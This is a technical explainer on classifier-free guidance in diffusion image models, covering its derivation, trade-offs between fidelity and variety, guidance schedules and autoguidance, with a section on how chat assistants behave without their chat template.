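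Real models differ widely. The first two rows below come from *Return of Unconditional Generation* (Li, Katabi and He, 2023), and the last from *From Pixels, Without Pre-training* (Balmaseda, Lin and Yang, 2026). All results are for ImageNet at 256 × 256 pixels without guidance.

| Image generator | FID with class labels | FID without labels | FID without labels, using generated representations |
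|---|---|---|---|
| LDM-8 | 17.41 | 39.13 | 11.30 |
| ADM | 10.94 | 26.21 | 6.24 |
| JiT-B/16 | 24.93 | 55.40 | 14.27 |

Removing the labels more than doubles FID in every row. The unlabelled models were trained only on unconditional generation, so a low rate of label dropout can't be the cause.

The usual explanation for why conditional models outperform unconditional ones is that the images of one class are easier to model than all the images together. A label lets one network act as a mixture of several models, and *Why Are Conditional Generative Models Better Than Unconditional Ones?* (2022) proves that the conditional model does better if adjusting the network's label input makes each class easier to fit than the whole dataset. Labels may also help by adding information from annotators, but this cannot be the only reason. *Visual Chain-of-Thought Diffusion Models* points to earlier work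 in which conditional models kept their advantage when the labels came from the images themselves, through self-supervised learning (training that needs no human annotation).

This also suggests a way to close the gap, which is to let the model make its own label. Li and colleagues do this in three steps:

1. A network trained by self-supervised learning turns each image into a representation, a list of 256 numbers that captures much of its content.
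2. A small diffusion model learns to generate new representations.
3. An image generator learns to produce images from representations, as it would from class labels.

The program first generates a representation, then an image to match it. It uses no human labels, yet its results in the last column of the table are better than the class-labelled results in every row. A representation can contain more detail than a class name, for instance that a dog is lying on grass. Li and colleagues also hid the representation in 10% of training cases, which allowed them to use guidance. With guidance, their best model reached an FID of 2.15, compared with 2.27 for DiT with class labels and guidance.

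*Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (2025) simplified the method by running the diffusion process directly on such representations and decoding the result into an image, so it needs no separate step to generate a label. It reached an FID of 4.96 without labels, using a form of guidance that doesn't require them. The paper lists 30.68 for a standard DiT without labels.

Balmaseda and colleagues train a single network to produce both the representations and the images, with no pretrained parts. This lowered the FID in the JiT row to 8.92. They also added the components one at a time in shorter training runs. Adding representation learning to image generation raised the accuracy of a classifier built on the network's features from 11% to 65%, but lowered FID only from 61.2 to 54.8. FID fell to 11.7 when they also gave the generator a representation as input. A network can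 thus contain detailed information about classes and still generate poorly without an input that specifies which kind of image to make.

This suggests an easy substitute for the null label in models that already accept class labels. When the user gives no label, the program can pick one at random, in proportion to its frequency in the data. In theory the output has the same distribution as with the null label, and this procedure produced the better scores in the "with class labels" column.

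### Chat assistants without their usual format

Developers pretrain a chat assistant on mostly ordinary text, then post-train it on example conversations and human preferences to teach it the assistant's manner. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that developers put these examples into a chat template, a fixed layout with markers for the system prompt, the user's messages and the assistant's replies. The template works as a label that the post-training examples have and ordinary pretraining text lacks.

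Pretraining includes plain text without the template, but the assistant's later training does not. Given such text, a model that learned both stages exactly would go back to writing like its pretraining data, but real assistants do so only partly.

In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) gave 16 open models short openings with no topic, such as "Actually," or a punctuation mark. The models often asked what the user wanted to discuss when the chat template was used, but without it they picked a subject, which tended to vary by model family. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models wrote about programming or mathematics in more than half of their samples. Llama models tended to write about literature, and Qwen models often produced multiple-choice exam questions, which Kwon and Zou think reflects exam material in the training data. *The Price of Format* (2025)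 likewise found that chat templates make a model's output less varied in topic and meaning.

About 7% of the samples ended in a phrase repeated over and over, and one from a Llama model contained working links to personal social-media accounts. More than a quarter of the repetitive samples from Qwen and GPT-OSS still contained polite assistant phrases such as "feel free to" or "let me know". The subjects a model writes about most often are a poor guide to its ability. GPT-OSS almost never wrote about law unprompted, but Kwon and Zou note that it isn't necessarily worse than the others on legal tests.

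To measure how much one habit depends on the template, Maczan (2026), in *As a Language Model*, asked eight open models about themselves and counted how often they denied having feelings or stressed their limits as an AI. The pretrained versions did so in 12% of their answers. After post-training, the rate was 36% in plain text and 53% with the template, so 24 points of the 41-point increase remained without the template. In plain text, the post-trained models' internal activations were, on average, 38% of the way from the pretrained model to the assistant with its template.

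Claims to feel or wonder, however, were most common when the assistants answered without the template. They appeared in 15% of those answers, compared with 5.5% of the pretrained models' answers and 1% of the assistants' answers with the template. The models were fairly old and had at most 9 billion parameters, so the exact percentages may not apply to current assistants.

In a larger comparison, the models' weights affected their predictions more than the prompt format did. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, tested how well 120 pretrained models and their post-trained versions predicted about 10,000 human decisions in bargaining and other repeated games. When each model used its normal format, the pretrained version predicted better in 213 of 235 valid comparisons, a ratio of almost 10 to 1. The ratio was still 5 to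 1 when both versions received the same plain text, so post-training had changed the models' predictions even where its label was missing.

Part of the assistant persona survives without the template, perhaps partly because post-training builds on what the model learned in pretraining. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) identifies a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to its assistant persona. When the researchers pushed two models that had only been pretrained in that direction, the models tended to write as helpful human characters. The researchers conclude that the assistant persona comes mainly from such characters in the pretraining data.

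The format also affects safety. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that changing the template can considerably alter how safely models trained on other models' outputs respond to harmful requests. No single part of the template was responsible.

Leaving out only the system prompt is a smaller change, since the markers for the user and the assistant remain. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) studied unintended habits that models pick up from particular parts of their post-training data. Adding Anthropic's published system prompts made these habits much rarer in its Claude models but did not remove them. The paper doesn't establish whether the prompts helped because they describe the right behaviour in detail or because any long context weakens the habits.

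*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) compared 72 system prompts with no system prompt. The prompts mostly changed a model's overall tendency to respond one way or the other, and had less effect on how well it told different kinds of request apart. On this evidence, a developer who relies on a system prompt to make an assistant cautious should expect its overall level of caution to change when the prompt is missing, but its ability to recognise harmful requests to stay about the same.

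## How guidance uses the unconditional prediction, and what its strength trades away

Guidance uses a diffusion model's unconditional prediction even when the user supplies a label. The guidance strength w sets how far it pushes the conditional prediction away from the unconditional one. This method developed from an earlier one that used a separate image classifier.

### Classifier guidance

In *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, Dhariwal and Nichol (2021) wanted a way to trade variety for realism in diffusion models, as was possible with older image generators. Simple methods, such as adding less noise during sampling, gave blurry images.

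They trained a classifier to recognise the class of an image at any noise level. At each sampling step, the program computes the gradient of the classifier's log probability for the requested class, which is the direction in which a small change to the image raises that probability fastest. It then shifts the mean of the next, slightly less noisy image from μ to

μ + s Σ ∇ log p(c|x_t)

where Σ is the covariance of the noise in that step and s is a scale the user chooses.

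By Bayes' rule, guidance with s = 1 should turn an unconditional model into a conditional one, but in practice it did not. The classifier gave the finished images about a 50% probability of belonging to the requested class, but they didn't look like that class, and FID rose from 26.2 to 33.0. At s = 10, the probability rose to nearly 100% and FID fell to 12.0.

Multiplying the gradient by s has the same effect as raising the classifier's probability to the power s. If the classifier assigns two images to the requested class with probabilities of 90% and 50%, the first gets 1.8 times the weight of the second at s = 1 and about 357 times the weight at s = 10. At large s, the samples are therefore mostly images that the classifier assigns to the class with high probability.

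The best results came from guiding a model that already received the class label. For ImageNet at 256 × 256 pixels, Dhariwal and Nichol report:

| Classifier scale | FID | Inception Score | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 10.94 | 101 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 4.59 | 187 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 9.11 | 284 | 0.88 | 0.32 |

Precision is the share of generated images that fall within the region covered by real images, and recall is the share of real images that fall within the region covered by generated ones. Low recall means the generator never produces images like some of the real ones. Guidance raised precision and lowered recall at both scales, while FID, which depends on both precision and recall, was best at the smaller scale.

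Ho and Salimans had two objections to this method. It needs an extra classifier that works on noisy images, so an off-the-shelf one isn't suitable. Following a classifier's gradient also resembles an adversarial attack, in which someone alters an image slightly to fool a classifier. FID and the Inception Score both rely on an image classifier, so the method could have improved these scores partly by fooling that classifier.

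### Deriving the guided prediction

Bayes' rule provides a classifier without training one. For a noisy image z,

p(c|z) = p(c) p(z|c) / p(z)

Taking logarithms and differentiating with respect to z removes p(c), which does not depend on z:

∇ log p(c|z) = ∇ log p(z|c) − ∇ log p(z)

The gradient of this implicit classifier is the conditional score minus the unconditional one. A model trained with label dropout can estimate both. Adding w times this gradient to the conditional score gives

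∇ log p(z|c) + w ∇ log p(c|z) = (1 + w) ∇ log p(z|c) − w ∇ log p(z)

A noise prediction is −σ times a score, so the same combination holds for noise predictions:

ε̃(z, c) = (1 + w) ε(z, c) − w ε(z)

Here ε(z) is the network's output for the null label. At w = 0 the formula gives ordinary conditional sampling, and at w = −1 it gives unconditional sampling. For positive w, it goes past the conditional prediction, away from the unconditional one.

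Many papers write the same rule as ε(z) + s(ε(z, c) − ε(z)), where s = 1 + w. According to *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning*, the DiT result of 2.27 mentioned earlier used s = 1.5, or w = 0.5.

Each step of guided sampling works as follows:

1. Run the network on the noisy image with the label.
2. Run it again on the same image with the null label.
3. Combine the two noise predictions using the formula.
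4. Use the result to estimate the clean image, and from that produce the image at the next lower noise level.

If the two scores are exact, the combined score at each noise level belongs to a density proportional to

p(z|c)^(1+w) p(z)^(−w)

or, equivalently, to p(z|c) p(c|z)^w. This is the tilted density. Ho and Salimans describe the effect as raising the conditional likelihood of a sample while lowering its unconditional likelihood. An image that is ten times as likely under the label "malamute" as in the dataset as a whole gains a factor of 10^w, and one that is equally likely under both gains nothing. Guidance therefore favours what is distinctive of a label over what is merely common.

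In the earlier example, where 80% of the data are dogs at −2 and the rest are cats at +2, guidance at w = 1 changes the cat score at the midpoint from 2 to 5.2, but the dog score only from −2 to −2.8. The dog score changes less because the unconditional prediction is already closer to it.

With a real network, the implicit classifier is only an analogy. The two noise predictions need not be gradients of any function, so their difference need not be the gradient of any classifier. Ho and Salimans consider this an advantage, because it means the sampler cannot be carrying out a gradient-based attack on a classifier. But it also means Bayes' rule does not guarantee good results, so they had to show by experiment that the method works.

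### A one-dimensional example

Suppose a dataset has two equally common classes, distributed as N(1, 1) and N(−1, 1), where N(m, v) is the normal distribution with mean m and variance v. The marginal distribution has mean 0 and variance 2, so N(0, 2) is a rough approximation that keeps the algebra short.

For a user who requests the class at 1, the logarithm of the tilted density is, up to a constant,

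−(1 + w)(x − 1)²/2 + w x²/4

This is again the logarithm of a normal density. Collecting the terms in x² and x gives

variance = 1 / (1 + w/2)
mean = (1 + w) / (1 + w/2)

As w increases from 1 to 3, the mean rises from 1.33 to 1.6 and the variance falls from 0.67 to 0.4, so the samples move away from the other class and bunch together. The share of samples below 0, on the other class's side, falls from 16% without guidance to 5% at w = 1 and 0.6% at w = 3.

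As w grows without limit, the mean approaches 2 and the variance approaches 0. The ratio p(x|c)/p(x) is largest at x = 2, so the implicit classifier assigns the class its highest probability there. But only about 16% of the real examples in the class lie above 2, so this point is quite far from the class average.

### What happens as the strength rises

Ho and Salimans measured the trade-off on ImageNet. The results below are for the 64 × 64 model trained with p_uncond = 0.1 and the 128 × 128 model with 256 sampling steps.

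| Guidance strength w | FID, 64 × 64 | Inception Score, 64 × 64 | FID, 128 × 128 | Inception Score, 128 × 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.80 | 53.7 | 7.27 | 82.5 |
| 0.1 | 1.55 | 66.1 | 4.53 | 106 |
| 0.3 | 3.03 | 92.8 | 2.43 | 158 |
| 1 | 12.6 | 170 | 7.86 | 298 |
| 2 | 21.0 | 226 | 15.9 | 377 |
| 4 | 26.2 | 260 | 21.5 | 421 |

FID is lowest at w = 0.1 for the small images and w = 0.3 for the larger ones. In the paper's tables, FID increases with w throughout the range between the setting with the best FID and the one with the best Inception Score, although the text describes it as decreasing.

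A little guidance improves both FID and Inception Score. The model that generates larger images gains more from guidance and needs more of it, perhaps because its unguided samples were further from the real images. Once FID reaches its minimum, stronger guidance continues to improve Inception Score but worsens FID. At w = 3, the images also have visibly saturated colours.

People use the word "quality" for three different properties of a generator's output, and guidance affects them differently.

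Fidelity is whether a single image looks like a sharp, coherent photograph. Precision measures this fairly directly. Stronger guidance usually improves fidelity up to a point, beyond which it distorts colours and shapes.

Samples can also be judged by how well they fit the label, which is the property guidance targets most directly. A realistic image can show the wrong animal, and the Inception Score does not detect this error. The probability a classifier assigns to the requested class can also mislead. Dhariwal and Nichol found that images given a probability of 50% did not look like the class.

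The last is how well the samples match the true distribution, including its variety. Recall and FID are sensitive to this. Guidance computed from exact predictions can only worsen the match, because the exact conditional model already reproduces the distribution at w = 0. A real model makes errors, and a small amount of guidance can correct more than it distorts, which is why FID falls and then rises as w increases.

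The best strength depends on which of the three a user needs. Someone who wants one good picture of a malamute may be happy at w = 3, but someone generating training data for a classifier needs a wide variety of malamutes. Ho and Salimans warn that losing variety matters most where some groups are already rare in the data.

Text-to-image users tend to choose strong guidance. *Initialization is Half the Battle* (2026) varied the guidance weight of Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open text-to-image model, from 3.5 to 7.5. Recall and the Vendi Score, which both measure variety, typically fell as the weight rose. Choosing the starting noise for diversity raised variety at every weight in this range, so guidance strength doesn't completely determine variety.

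### The cost of a second prediction

Guidance doubles the computation per step if one network makes both the conditional and unconditional predictions. Processing the two inputs as one batch may save time, but it doesn't reduce the computation.

Comparisons at an equal number of steps therefore favor the method. The classifier-guided model of Dhariwal and Nichol reached an FID of 2.97 on ImageNet at 128 × 128 pixels with about 250 steps. Ho and Salimans reached 2.43 with 256 steps, but this took 512 network runs. With 128 steps, which took about as many runs as the classifier-guided model, their best FID was 3.02.

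A classifier can be much smaller than a generator, so classifier guidance can need less computation at sampling time than classifier-free guidance. Ho and Salimans suggest feeding in the label only in the later layers of the network so that the conditional and unconditional predictions could share the earlier layers' computation, but they did not test this.

### Why guided samples do not follow the tilted density

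The derivation is correct at each noise level taken alone. But a sampler passes through many noise levels, and its output follows the tilted density only if the density at every level is a noisy version of that tilted density. Tilting the noisy data does not achieve this because, as Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues (2024) point out in *What does guidance do?*, tilting a distribution and then adding noise gives a different result from adding noise and then tilting.

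In the earlier example, 70% of the 800 dog photographs and 10% of the 200 cat photographs are outdoors. The animal is clearly visible in a clean photograph, so p(cat|x) is 1 for every cat, indoors or out. Tilting by any w therefore changes nothing, and 10% of the cats should still be outdoors.

Enough noise hides the animal but leaves the green of the background visible. Of the 580 outdoor photographs, 20 show a cat (about 3%), compared with 180 of the 420 indoor ones (about 43%). At this noise level, a tilt with w = 1 lowers the outdoor share for "cat" from 10% to about 0.9% and raises it for "dog" from 70% to about 80%. Guidance applied here would steer cats indoors, and the sampler would be unlikely to move them back outdoors once the animal became visible. With 500 photographs of each animal, the same tilt would leave 1.8% of cats outdoors, so the result depends on the mix of examples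 under the null label.

Chidambaram and colleagues prove that something similar happens with two classes on separate intervals of a line, placed symmetrically around zero. The tilted density is the same for every positive w, because the classifier assigns every point in an interval to its class with certainty. Yet as w grows, nearly all the guided samples gather at the edge of the requested interval furthest from the other class, so they lose variety and become extreme examples of their class.

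Bradley and Nakkiran (2024), in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, solved one case exactly and showed that the result of guidance depends on the sampler. A stochastic sampler adds a little fresh noise at each step, as in the formula given at the start. A deterministic sampler adds none, so the starting noise fixes the final image. The two samplers produce the same distribution without guidance but different distributions with it.

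Their case has a conditional variance of 1 and a marginal variance of 2, as in the one-dimensional example above. The variances below come from their formulas, and the means come from solving the same sampling equations for a class centred on 1.

| w | Tilted density: mean, variance | Stochastic sampler: mean, variance | Deterministic sampler: mean, variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00 |
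| 1 | 1.33, 0.67 | 1.50, 0.58 | 1.62, 0.50 |
| 3 | 1.60, 0.40 | 1.88, 0.28 | 2.22, 0.13 |

Both samplers move the samples further than the tilted density does and make them less varied. At w = 3, the deterministic sampler's mean passes 2, the limit for the tilted density. The cause is the early steps, when the variance t of the added noise is large. The conditional and unconditional scores agree at x = 2 + t, so guidance in those steps pulls the samples towards points much further out, and the later steps don't fully undo this.

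The overshoot can be far larger when the true marginal, a mixture of N(1, 1) and N(−1, 1), replaces the approximation N(0, 2). Chidambaram and colleagues prove that in this case, for large w, the deterministic sampler almost always ends beyond √w. The peak of the tilted density moves out only in proportion to the logarithm of w.

Bradley and Nakkiran also find that, in the limit of very small steps, each guided step of the stochastic sampler is instead the sum of two moves. A "predictor" takes a deterministic denoising step using the conditional score alone. A "corrector" then takes one step of Langevin dynamics, a method that draws samples from a density by repeatedly moving along its score and adding noise. The corrector's target density is the tilted density at the current noise level, but with strength 2w instead of w. One step is too short to reach that density before the noise level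 changes, so the result depends on the whole path.

For the deterministic sampler, Jiang and Ma (2026), in *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design*, derive an exact formula for the final distribution. It is the tilted density multiplied by a penalty,

exp( −½ w(1 + w) ∫ g² ‖∇ log p(x_t|c) − ∇ log p(x_t)‖² dt )

where the integral runs along the path that ends at the sample, and g² is the rate at which the forward process adds noise. The bigger the disagreement between the conditional and unconditional scores along the path, the less likely the sample. If the disagreement were the same on every path, the penalty would cancel when the density was normalised, and the sampler would draw from the tilted density after all. The formula is exact but hard to use directly, since it requires following the path of each sample.

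Errors in the learned scores make strong guidance even riskier. In the two-interval case, a guided path swings out past the edge of the data before coming back, and the network's predictions are less reliable there because it has seen few examples. Chidambaram and colleagues show that a score error of any nonzero size can cause sufficiently strong guidance to leave almost all samples outside the data. They suggest choosing the largest w at which the path does not swing out and return, and tested versions of this rule on synthetic data and images.

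### Why guidance helps anyway

Users prefer guided images even though the sampler misses its target distribution. Bradley and Nakkiran distinguish two possible reasons for this preference. Guidance may distort the true distribution in a way that people like, or it may reduce the effect of the model's errors.

The distortion from guidance could improve images by moving them away from the training data, since training images from the web are often cluttered or poor. A model that matched the data perfectly would produce clutter too, and an isolated subject against a plain background can look better than the average real photograph.

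On the other account, a model's predictions are most accurate where data are plentiful, and guidance keeps samples there. Bradley and Nakkiran demonstrate this with a small network trained on a class that has one dominant cluster and several rare ones. Without guidance, the network's samples differed from those of an exact model mainly in the sparse regions. Guidance concentrated both models' samples around the dominant cluster and reduced the difference.

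Some of their images also support the second account. Using Stable Diffusion XL, a larger text-to-image model, they added many Langevin steps at each noise level and sometimes got good images without guidance (w = 0). Without guidance, the extra steps reduce sampling errors but do not tilt the distribution. They present these images only as a check on the theory, and they expect both mechanisms to play a part.

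### Does the problem disappear in many dimensions?

The examples so far have one dimension, but a 256 × 256 colour image has almost 200,000. *Understanding Classifier-Free Guidance* (Pavasovic, Verbeek and colleagues, 2025) argues that guidance does much less damage in high dimensions.

They analyse two well-separated normal clusters as the number of dimensions d grows. Sampling then has two phases. In the first, at high noise, the sample could still end up in either cluster, and the conditional and unconditional scores differ. Many dimensions each carry a little evidence about the sample's cluster, so its cluster is settled while it is still very noisy. From then on p(c|z) is practically 1, the two scores coincide, and guidance has no effect.

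Guidance therefore acts only in the phase that chooses the cluster, and the rest of the sampling fills in the details as it would without guidance. For finite d, the mean still overshoots and the variance still shrinks, but the relative overshoot falls as 1/√d, so it should be about ten times smaller in 200 dimensions than in 2. In their simulations at d = 200, the guided samples were almost indistinguishable from the true distribution even at w = 15.

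Real models show part of this pattern. In two class-conditional and two text-to-image models, the difference between the two predictions first grew during sampling and then faded. But real models lose a lot of variety under guidance, even though their images have far more than 200 dimensions.

The two-cluster theory cannot explain much of that loss, because in it guidance changes the variation within a cluster only along the line joining the two centres. *Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models* (2025) makes this criticism of the simplified settings in earlier theory generally. A real class has subtypes, such as malamutes in snow and malamutes on a sofa, and guidance may favour some of them over others.

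Whether samples gather at the edge also depends on how the classes are arranged. *Angle Domain Guidance* (2025) analyses many classes in many dimensions and finds that this happens only for "surface" classes, those on the outside of the collection. Two classes on a line are both on the outside, so the simple examples make the effect look more general than it is.

*Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) changes a different assumption. Earlier theory mostly assumed that the unconditional model represents every class perfectly. In practice, unconditional samples are much worse than conditional ones, so the paper models the unconditional distribution as a single broad normal distribution and the conditional one as a mixture of normal components, one for each subtype. The components have the same covariance and lie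 at equal distances from the centre of the broad distribution.

These assumptions make it possible to solve for the guided distribution exactly, and the solution shows two effects of guidance. Guidance multiplies each subtype's offset from the centre by 1 + w, which exaggerates the subtype's features. It also concentrates the samples around a single point, the image that the deterministic sampler produces when the starting noise is zero. For any given w this concentration is limited, so the samples do not all become identical.

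As an example of the first effect, suppose subtypes are centred on −3 and +3 and a broad distribution is centred on 0. At w = 2, the components sit at −9 and +9 before the concentration, which then trims their outer tails and skews them back towards the middle. Pfrommer and colleagues found signs of both effects in large pretrained image models, along the directions the theory predicts.

The contrast with Pavasovic and colleagues comes from the quality of the unconditional prediction. If it is accurate, it matches the conditional prediction as soon as the class is clear, and guidance stops having an effect. When the unconditional prediction is too coarse to ever resolve the subtypes, the two predictions still differ and guidance continues to distort the sample. Real models probably fall between these cases, since their predictions do converge late in sampling but their unconditional samples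 are poor.

### Guidance at only some noise levels

If guidance helps at some noise levels and hurts at others, a sampler can apply it only where it helps. *Applying Guidance in a Limited Interval Improves Sample and Distribution Quality* (Kynkäänniemi, Aittala and colleagues, 2024) turned guidance on at one noise level and off at a lower one, with a constant strength in between.

The first test used a one-dimensional class with two clusters and exact scores. Guidance at all noise levels with w = 5 pushed the samples far from the data early in sampling, and one cluster almost vanished from the output. Turning guidance off at high noise restored that cluster. Turning it off at low noise as well made little difference.

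Image models behaved similarly. At high noise levels, guidance pushed the images for a prompt towards a few "template" compositions. At middle noise levels it made the images crisper, and at low levels it was largely unnecessary. The table gives FID on ImageNet at 512 × 512 pixels, with the best guidance strength for each setting.

| Model | FID, guidance at all levels | Best w | FID, limited interval | Best w |
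|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDM2-S | 2.23 | 0.4 | 1.68 | 1.1 |
| EDM2-XXL | 1.81 | 0.2 | 1.40 | 1.0 |
| DiT-XL/2 | 3.04 | 0.5 | 2.40 | 1.5 |

The best setting for EDM2-XXL used guidance in only 6 of 32 steps. In each model, limiting guidance to an interval allowed a higher strength and made FID less sensitive to the exact strength. The gain came mainly from greater variety, as recall rose while precision hardly changed.

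The method also avoids some of the extra computation. DiT uses one network for both predictions, so 250 guided steps take 500 runs. Guiding only the 75 steps in the best interval reduces the total to 325. The saving is smaller for EDM2 because its unconditional predictions can come from a smaller network.

To find the interval, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues recommend setting the lower limit to zero, finding the upper limit, and then adjusting the lower one. They also tried switching guidance on or off at one step at a time to see which steps mattered, but this consistently underestimated the harm from guidance, because it builds up over consecutive steps. Replacing the sharp limits with a gradual rise and fall in strength brought no improvement.

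Other methods vary the strength continuously. In Jiang and Ma's formula, the effect of guidance at each moment is proportional to the rate at which the forward process adds noise. That rate varies by a factor of roughly 100 over the usual noise schedule and is highest at high noise, so a constant w weights the early sampling steps most heavily. Their guidance schedule divides the strength by this rate, and also weakens guidance where the image contains almost no signal and where small score errors would have a large effect. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.1 and XL, it reduced the colour saturation caused by strong guidance and gave a better balance between fidelity and variety. On 1.5 and 2.1, it also reached the same quality in fewer steps.

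*Information-Theoretic Classifier-Free Guidance with Adaptive Schedule Optimization* (2026) learns the guidance schedule instead of deriving it by hand. In one example image, strong early guidance introduced a wrong structure that later steps never repaired. The learned schedule started with weaker guidance and avoided the mistake. Across four models, the learned schedules gave a better trade-off between consistency with the label and FID than constant guidance.

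The size of the benefit varies a good deal between models. Pavasovic and colleagues compared constant guidance with a limited interval on several of them:

| Model and test data | FID, constant | FID, limited interval | Recall, constant | Recall, limited interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiT-XL/2, ImageNet 256 × 256 | 2.24 | 1.97 | 0.575 | 0.602 |
| EDM2-S, ImageNet 512 × 512 | 2.23 | 1.69 | 0.582 | 0.598 |
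| MMDiT, captioned web images | 8.6 | 8.58 | 0.562 | 0.553 |
| MMDiT with flow matching, COCO captions | 5.2 | 5.0 | 0.594 | 0.608 |

The class-conditional models improved clearly, but the text-to-image models improved little or not at all. On another text-to-image model, MDTv2, guidance at all levels gave a better FID than any limited interval. Pavasovic and colleagues' own method varies the guidance strength with the size of the difference between the two predictions. It improved FID and recall over constant guidance on all five models, though the gains were again small on the text-to-image models.

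The best interval also depends on the measure. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues repeated their search with a version of FID that uses image features from DINOv2, a network trained without labels. For EDM2-XXL, the best strength rose from w = 1.0 to w = 1.9, and the best interval moved towards higher noise, only partly overlapping the best interval under the original FID.

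## When the unconditional prediction is poor or replaced

Guidance takes the conditional noise prediction and adds w times its difference from a reference prediction r(z):

ε̃(z, c) = ε(z, c) + w [ε(z, c) − r(z)]

In standard guidance, r(z) is the network's output for the null label, but the formula works with any other prediction. Researchers have tried many. Some improved their images by using a more accurate unconditional prediction, and others by using a deliberately worsened reference.

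### Fine-tuned models lose their unconditional mode

Developers often build a conditional image generator by fine-tuning a general text-to-image model, the base model, on a smaller dataset with a new kind of label. Given a picture of an object and a camera movement, Zero-1-to-3 draws the object from the new viewpoint. Versatile Diffusion produces variations on an image, and InstructPix2Pix edits an image according to a written instruction. All three started from Stable Diffusion, and their developers used label dropout during fine-tuning so that guidance would work.

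In *Unconditional Priors Matter! Improving Conditional Generation of Fine-Tuned Diffusion Models*, Phunyaphibarn, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated 5,000 images without a label from each of these models and from three general text-to-image models.

| Model | Inception Score without a label |
|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 14.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 12.6 |
| PixArt-α | 9.2 |
| Zero-1-to-3 | 9.1 |
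| InstructPix2Pix | 5.9 |
| Versatile Diffusion | 2.7 |

They blame how fine-tuning splits training examples and network capacity between the conditional and unconditional tasks. The unconditional distribution is harder to learn, yet typical dropout rates of 5–20% give it only a small share of the examples. Small datasets and repeated fine-tuning make this worse. Versatile Diffusion, which has the lowest score, went through three stages of fine-tuning.

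The scores probably overstate the damage. After fine-tuning, the null label should represent the new dataset, not the old one. A model that had perfectly learned a collection of single objects would still get a low Inception Score because its images would lack variety. But the sample images also look unrealistic and lack detail, which a narrower dataset doesn't explain.

The remedy needs no training. At each sampling step, Phunyaphibarn and colleagues take the conditional prediction from the fine-tuned model and the unconditional prediction from its base model. They also tried other general models in place of the base model.

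| Fine-tuned model | Measure | Own unconditional prediction | Base model's | Stable Diffusion 2.1's | PixArt-α's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-1-to-3 | LPIPS (lower is better) | 0.182 | 0.163 | 0.158 | 0.169 |
| Versatile Diffusion | FID (lower is better) | 8.38 | 6.68 | 7.80 | 6.29 |
| InstructPix2Pix | Image Reward (higher is better) | −0.510 | −0.460 | −0.464 | −0.363 |

LPIPS uses a neural network to measure how different a generated view looks from the true one, and Image Reward predicts which images people prefer. Every substitute unconditional prediction gave better results than the model's own. PixArt-α's prediction improved Zero-1-to-3 even though the two models have nearly equal unconditional Inception Scores, so the Inception Score is a poor guide to how well a prediction works as a reference.

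The gains were smaller for DynamiCrafter, which animates a still image. Seven of nine video measures improved, each by less than a point, while the amount of motion fell from 59.6 to 57.3. DynamiCrafter and InstructPix2Pix both take two labels, an image and a text, and their guidance formula also uses a prediction made with the image but no text. That prediction also comes from label dropout, and the base model can't replace it because it was not trained with the image label.

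An experiment with DiT gives some evidence about the cause. Phunyaphibarn and colleagues fine-tuned the model on three datasets, each for 20,000 steps with a batch size of 64 and a label dropout rate of 10%, so each run included about 128,000 examples with the null label. If training used every image, each of the 108,754 photographs in the scene dataset SUN397 appeared without its label about once, and each of the 9,145 in Caltech101 about 14 times. Replacing the fine-tuned model's unconditional prediction with the original DiT's lowered FID from 17.12 to 14.51 on SUN397 and from 18.31 to 17.67 on Food101, which is about as large as SUN397. On Caltech101 it made no real difference (24.05 against 24.15).

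Methods that fine-tune through an added adapter, such as ControlNet, damage the unconditional mode less, and substitution helps them less. Substitution also requires keeping a second model in memory. For Zero-1-to-3, this doubled memory use to 10 gigabytes and raised the time per image from 2.9 to 3.6 seconds.

Strong guidance makes a poor reference more harmful, because any error in r(z) shifts the guided prediction by w times as much in the opposite direction. In a smaller test with 5,000 images, Versatile Diffusion's FID rose from 38.0 to 44.8 as w increased from 1.5 to 6.5. With the base model's prediction as the reference, it stayed between 35.2 and 36.1.

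### Autoguidance: a worse version of the same model

So far, a better unconditional prediction has meant better images, but Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2024) improved images by using a worse model as the reference in *Guiding a Diffusion Model with a Bad Version of Itself*. Their method, autoguidance, uses a smaller or less-trained version of the main model and gives both models the same label.

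The idea comes from their explanation of why standard guidance makes images sharper as well as truer to the label. Training penalises a diffusion model heavily for missing any real image, so a model with limited capacity spreads its distribution too widely and sometimes produces broken images from its edges. The unconditional prediction has a harder task and less training, so its distribution is even more spread out. Guidance pushes samples away from the unconditional prediction, which moves them towards the data as well as towards the requested class.

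A one-dimensional example shows how guidance can pull samples inward even without labels. Suppose the true distribution at some noise level is N(0, 1), but the main model has learned N(0, 1.2) and a weaker model N(0, 1.6). At x = 3, the true score is −3, the main model's is −2.5 and the weaker model's is −1.875, so both models pull too weakly towards the centre. Guidance adds w × (−2.5 + 1.875) = −0.625w to the main model's score, and at w = 0.8 the result equals the true score of −3.

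On ImageNet at 512 × 512 pixels, autoguidance did better than standard guidance, even when standard guidance was limited to its best interval of noise levels:

| Model | FID, no guidance | Standard guidance | Limited interval | Autoguidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDM2-S | 2.56 | 2.23 | 1.68 | 1.34 |
| EDM2-XXL | 1.91 | 1.81 | 1.40 | 1.25 |

The reference model for EDM2-S was one size smaller and received a sixteenth of the training, which added only 3.6% to the training compute. Shorter training mattered more than smaller size, giving an FID of 1.51 on its own, compared with 2.13 for smaller size alone.

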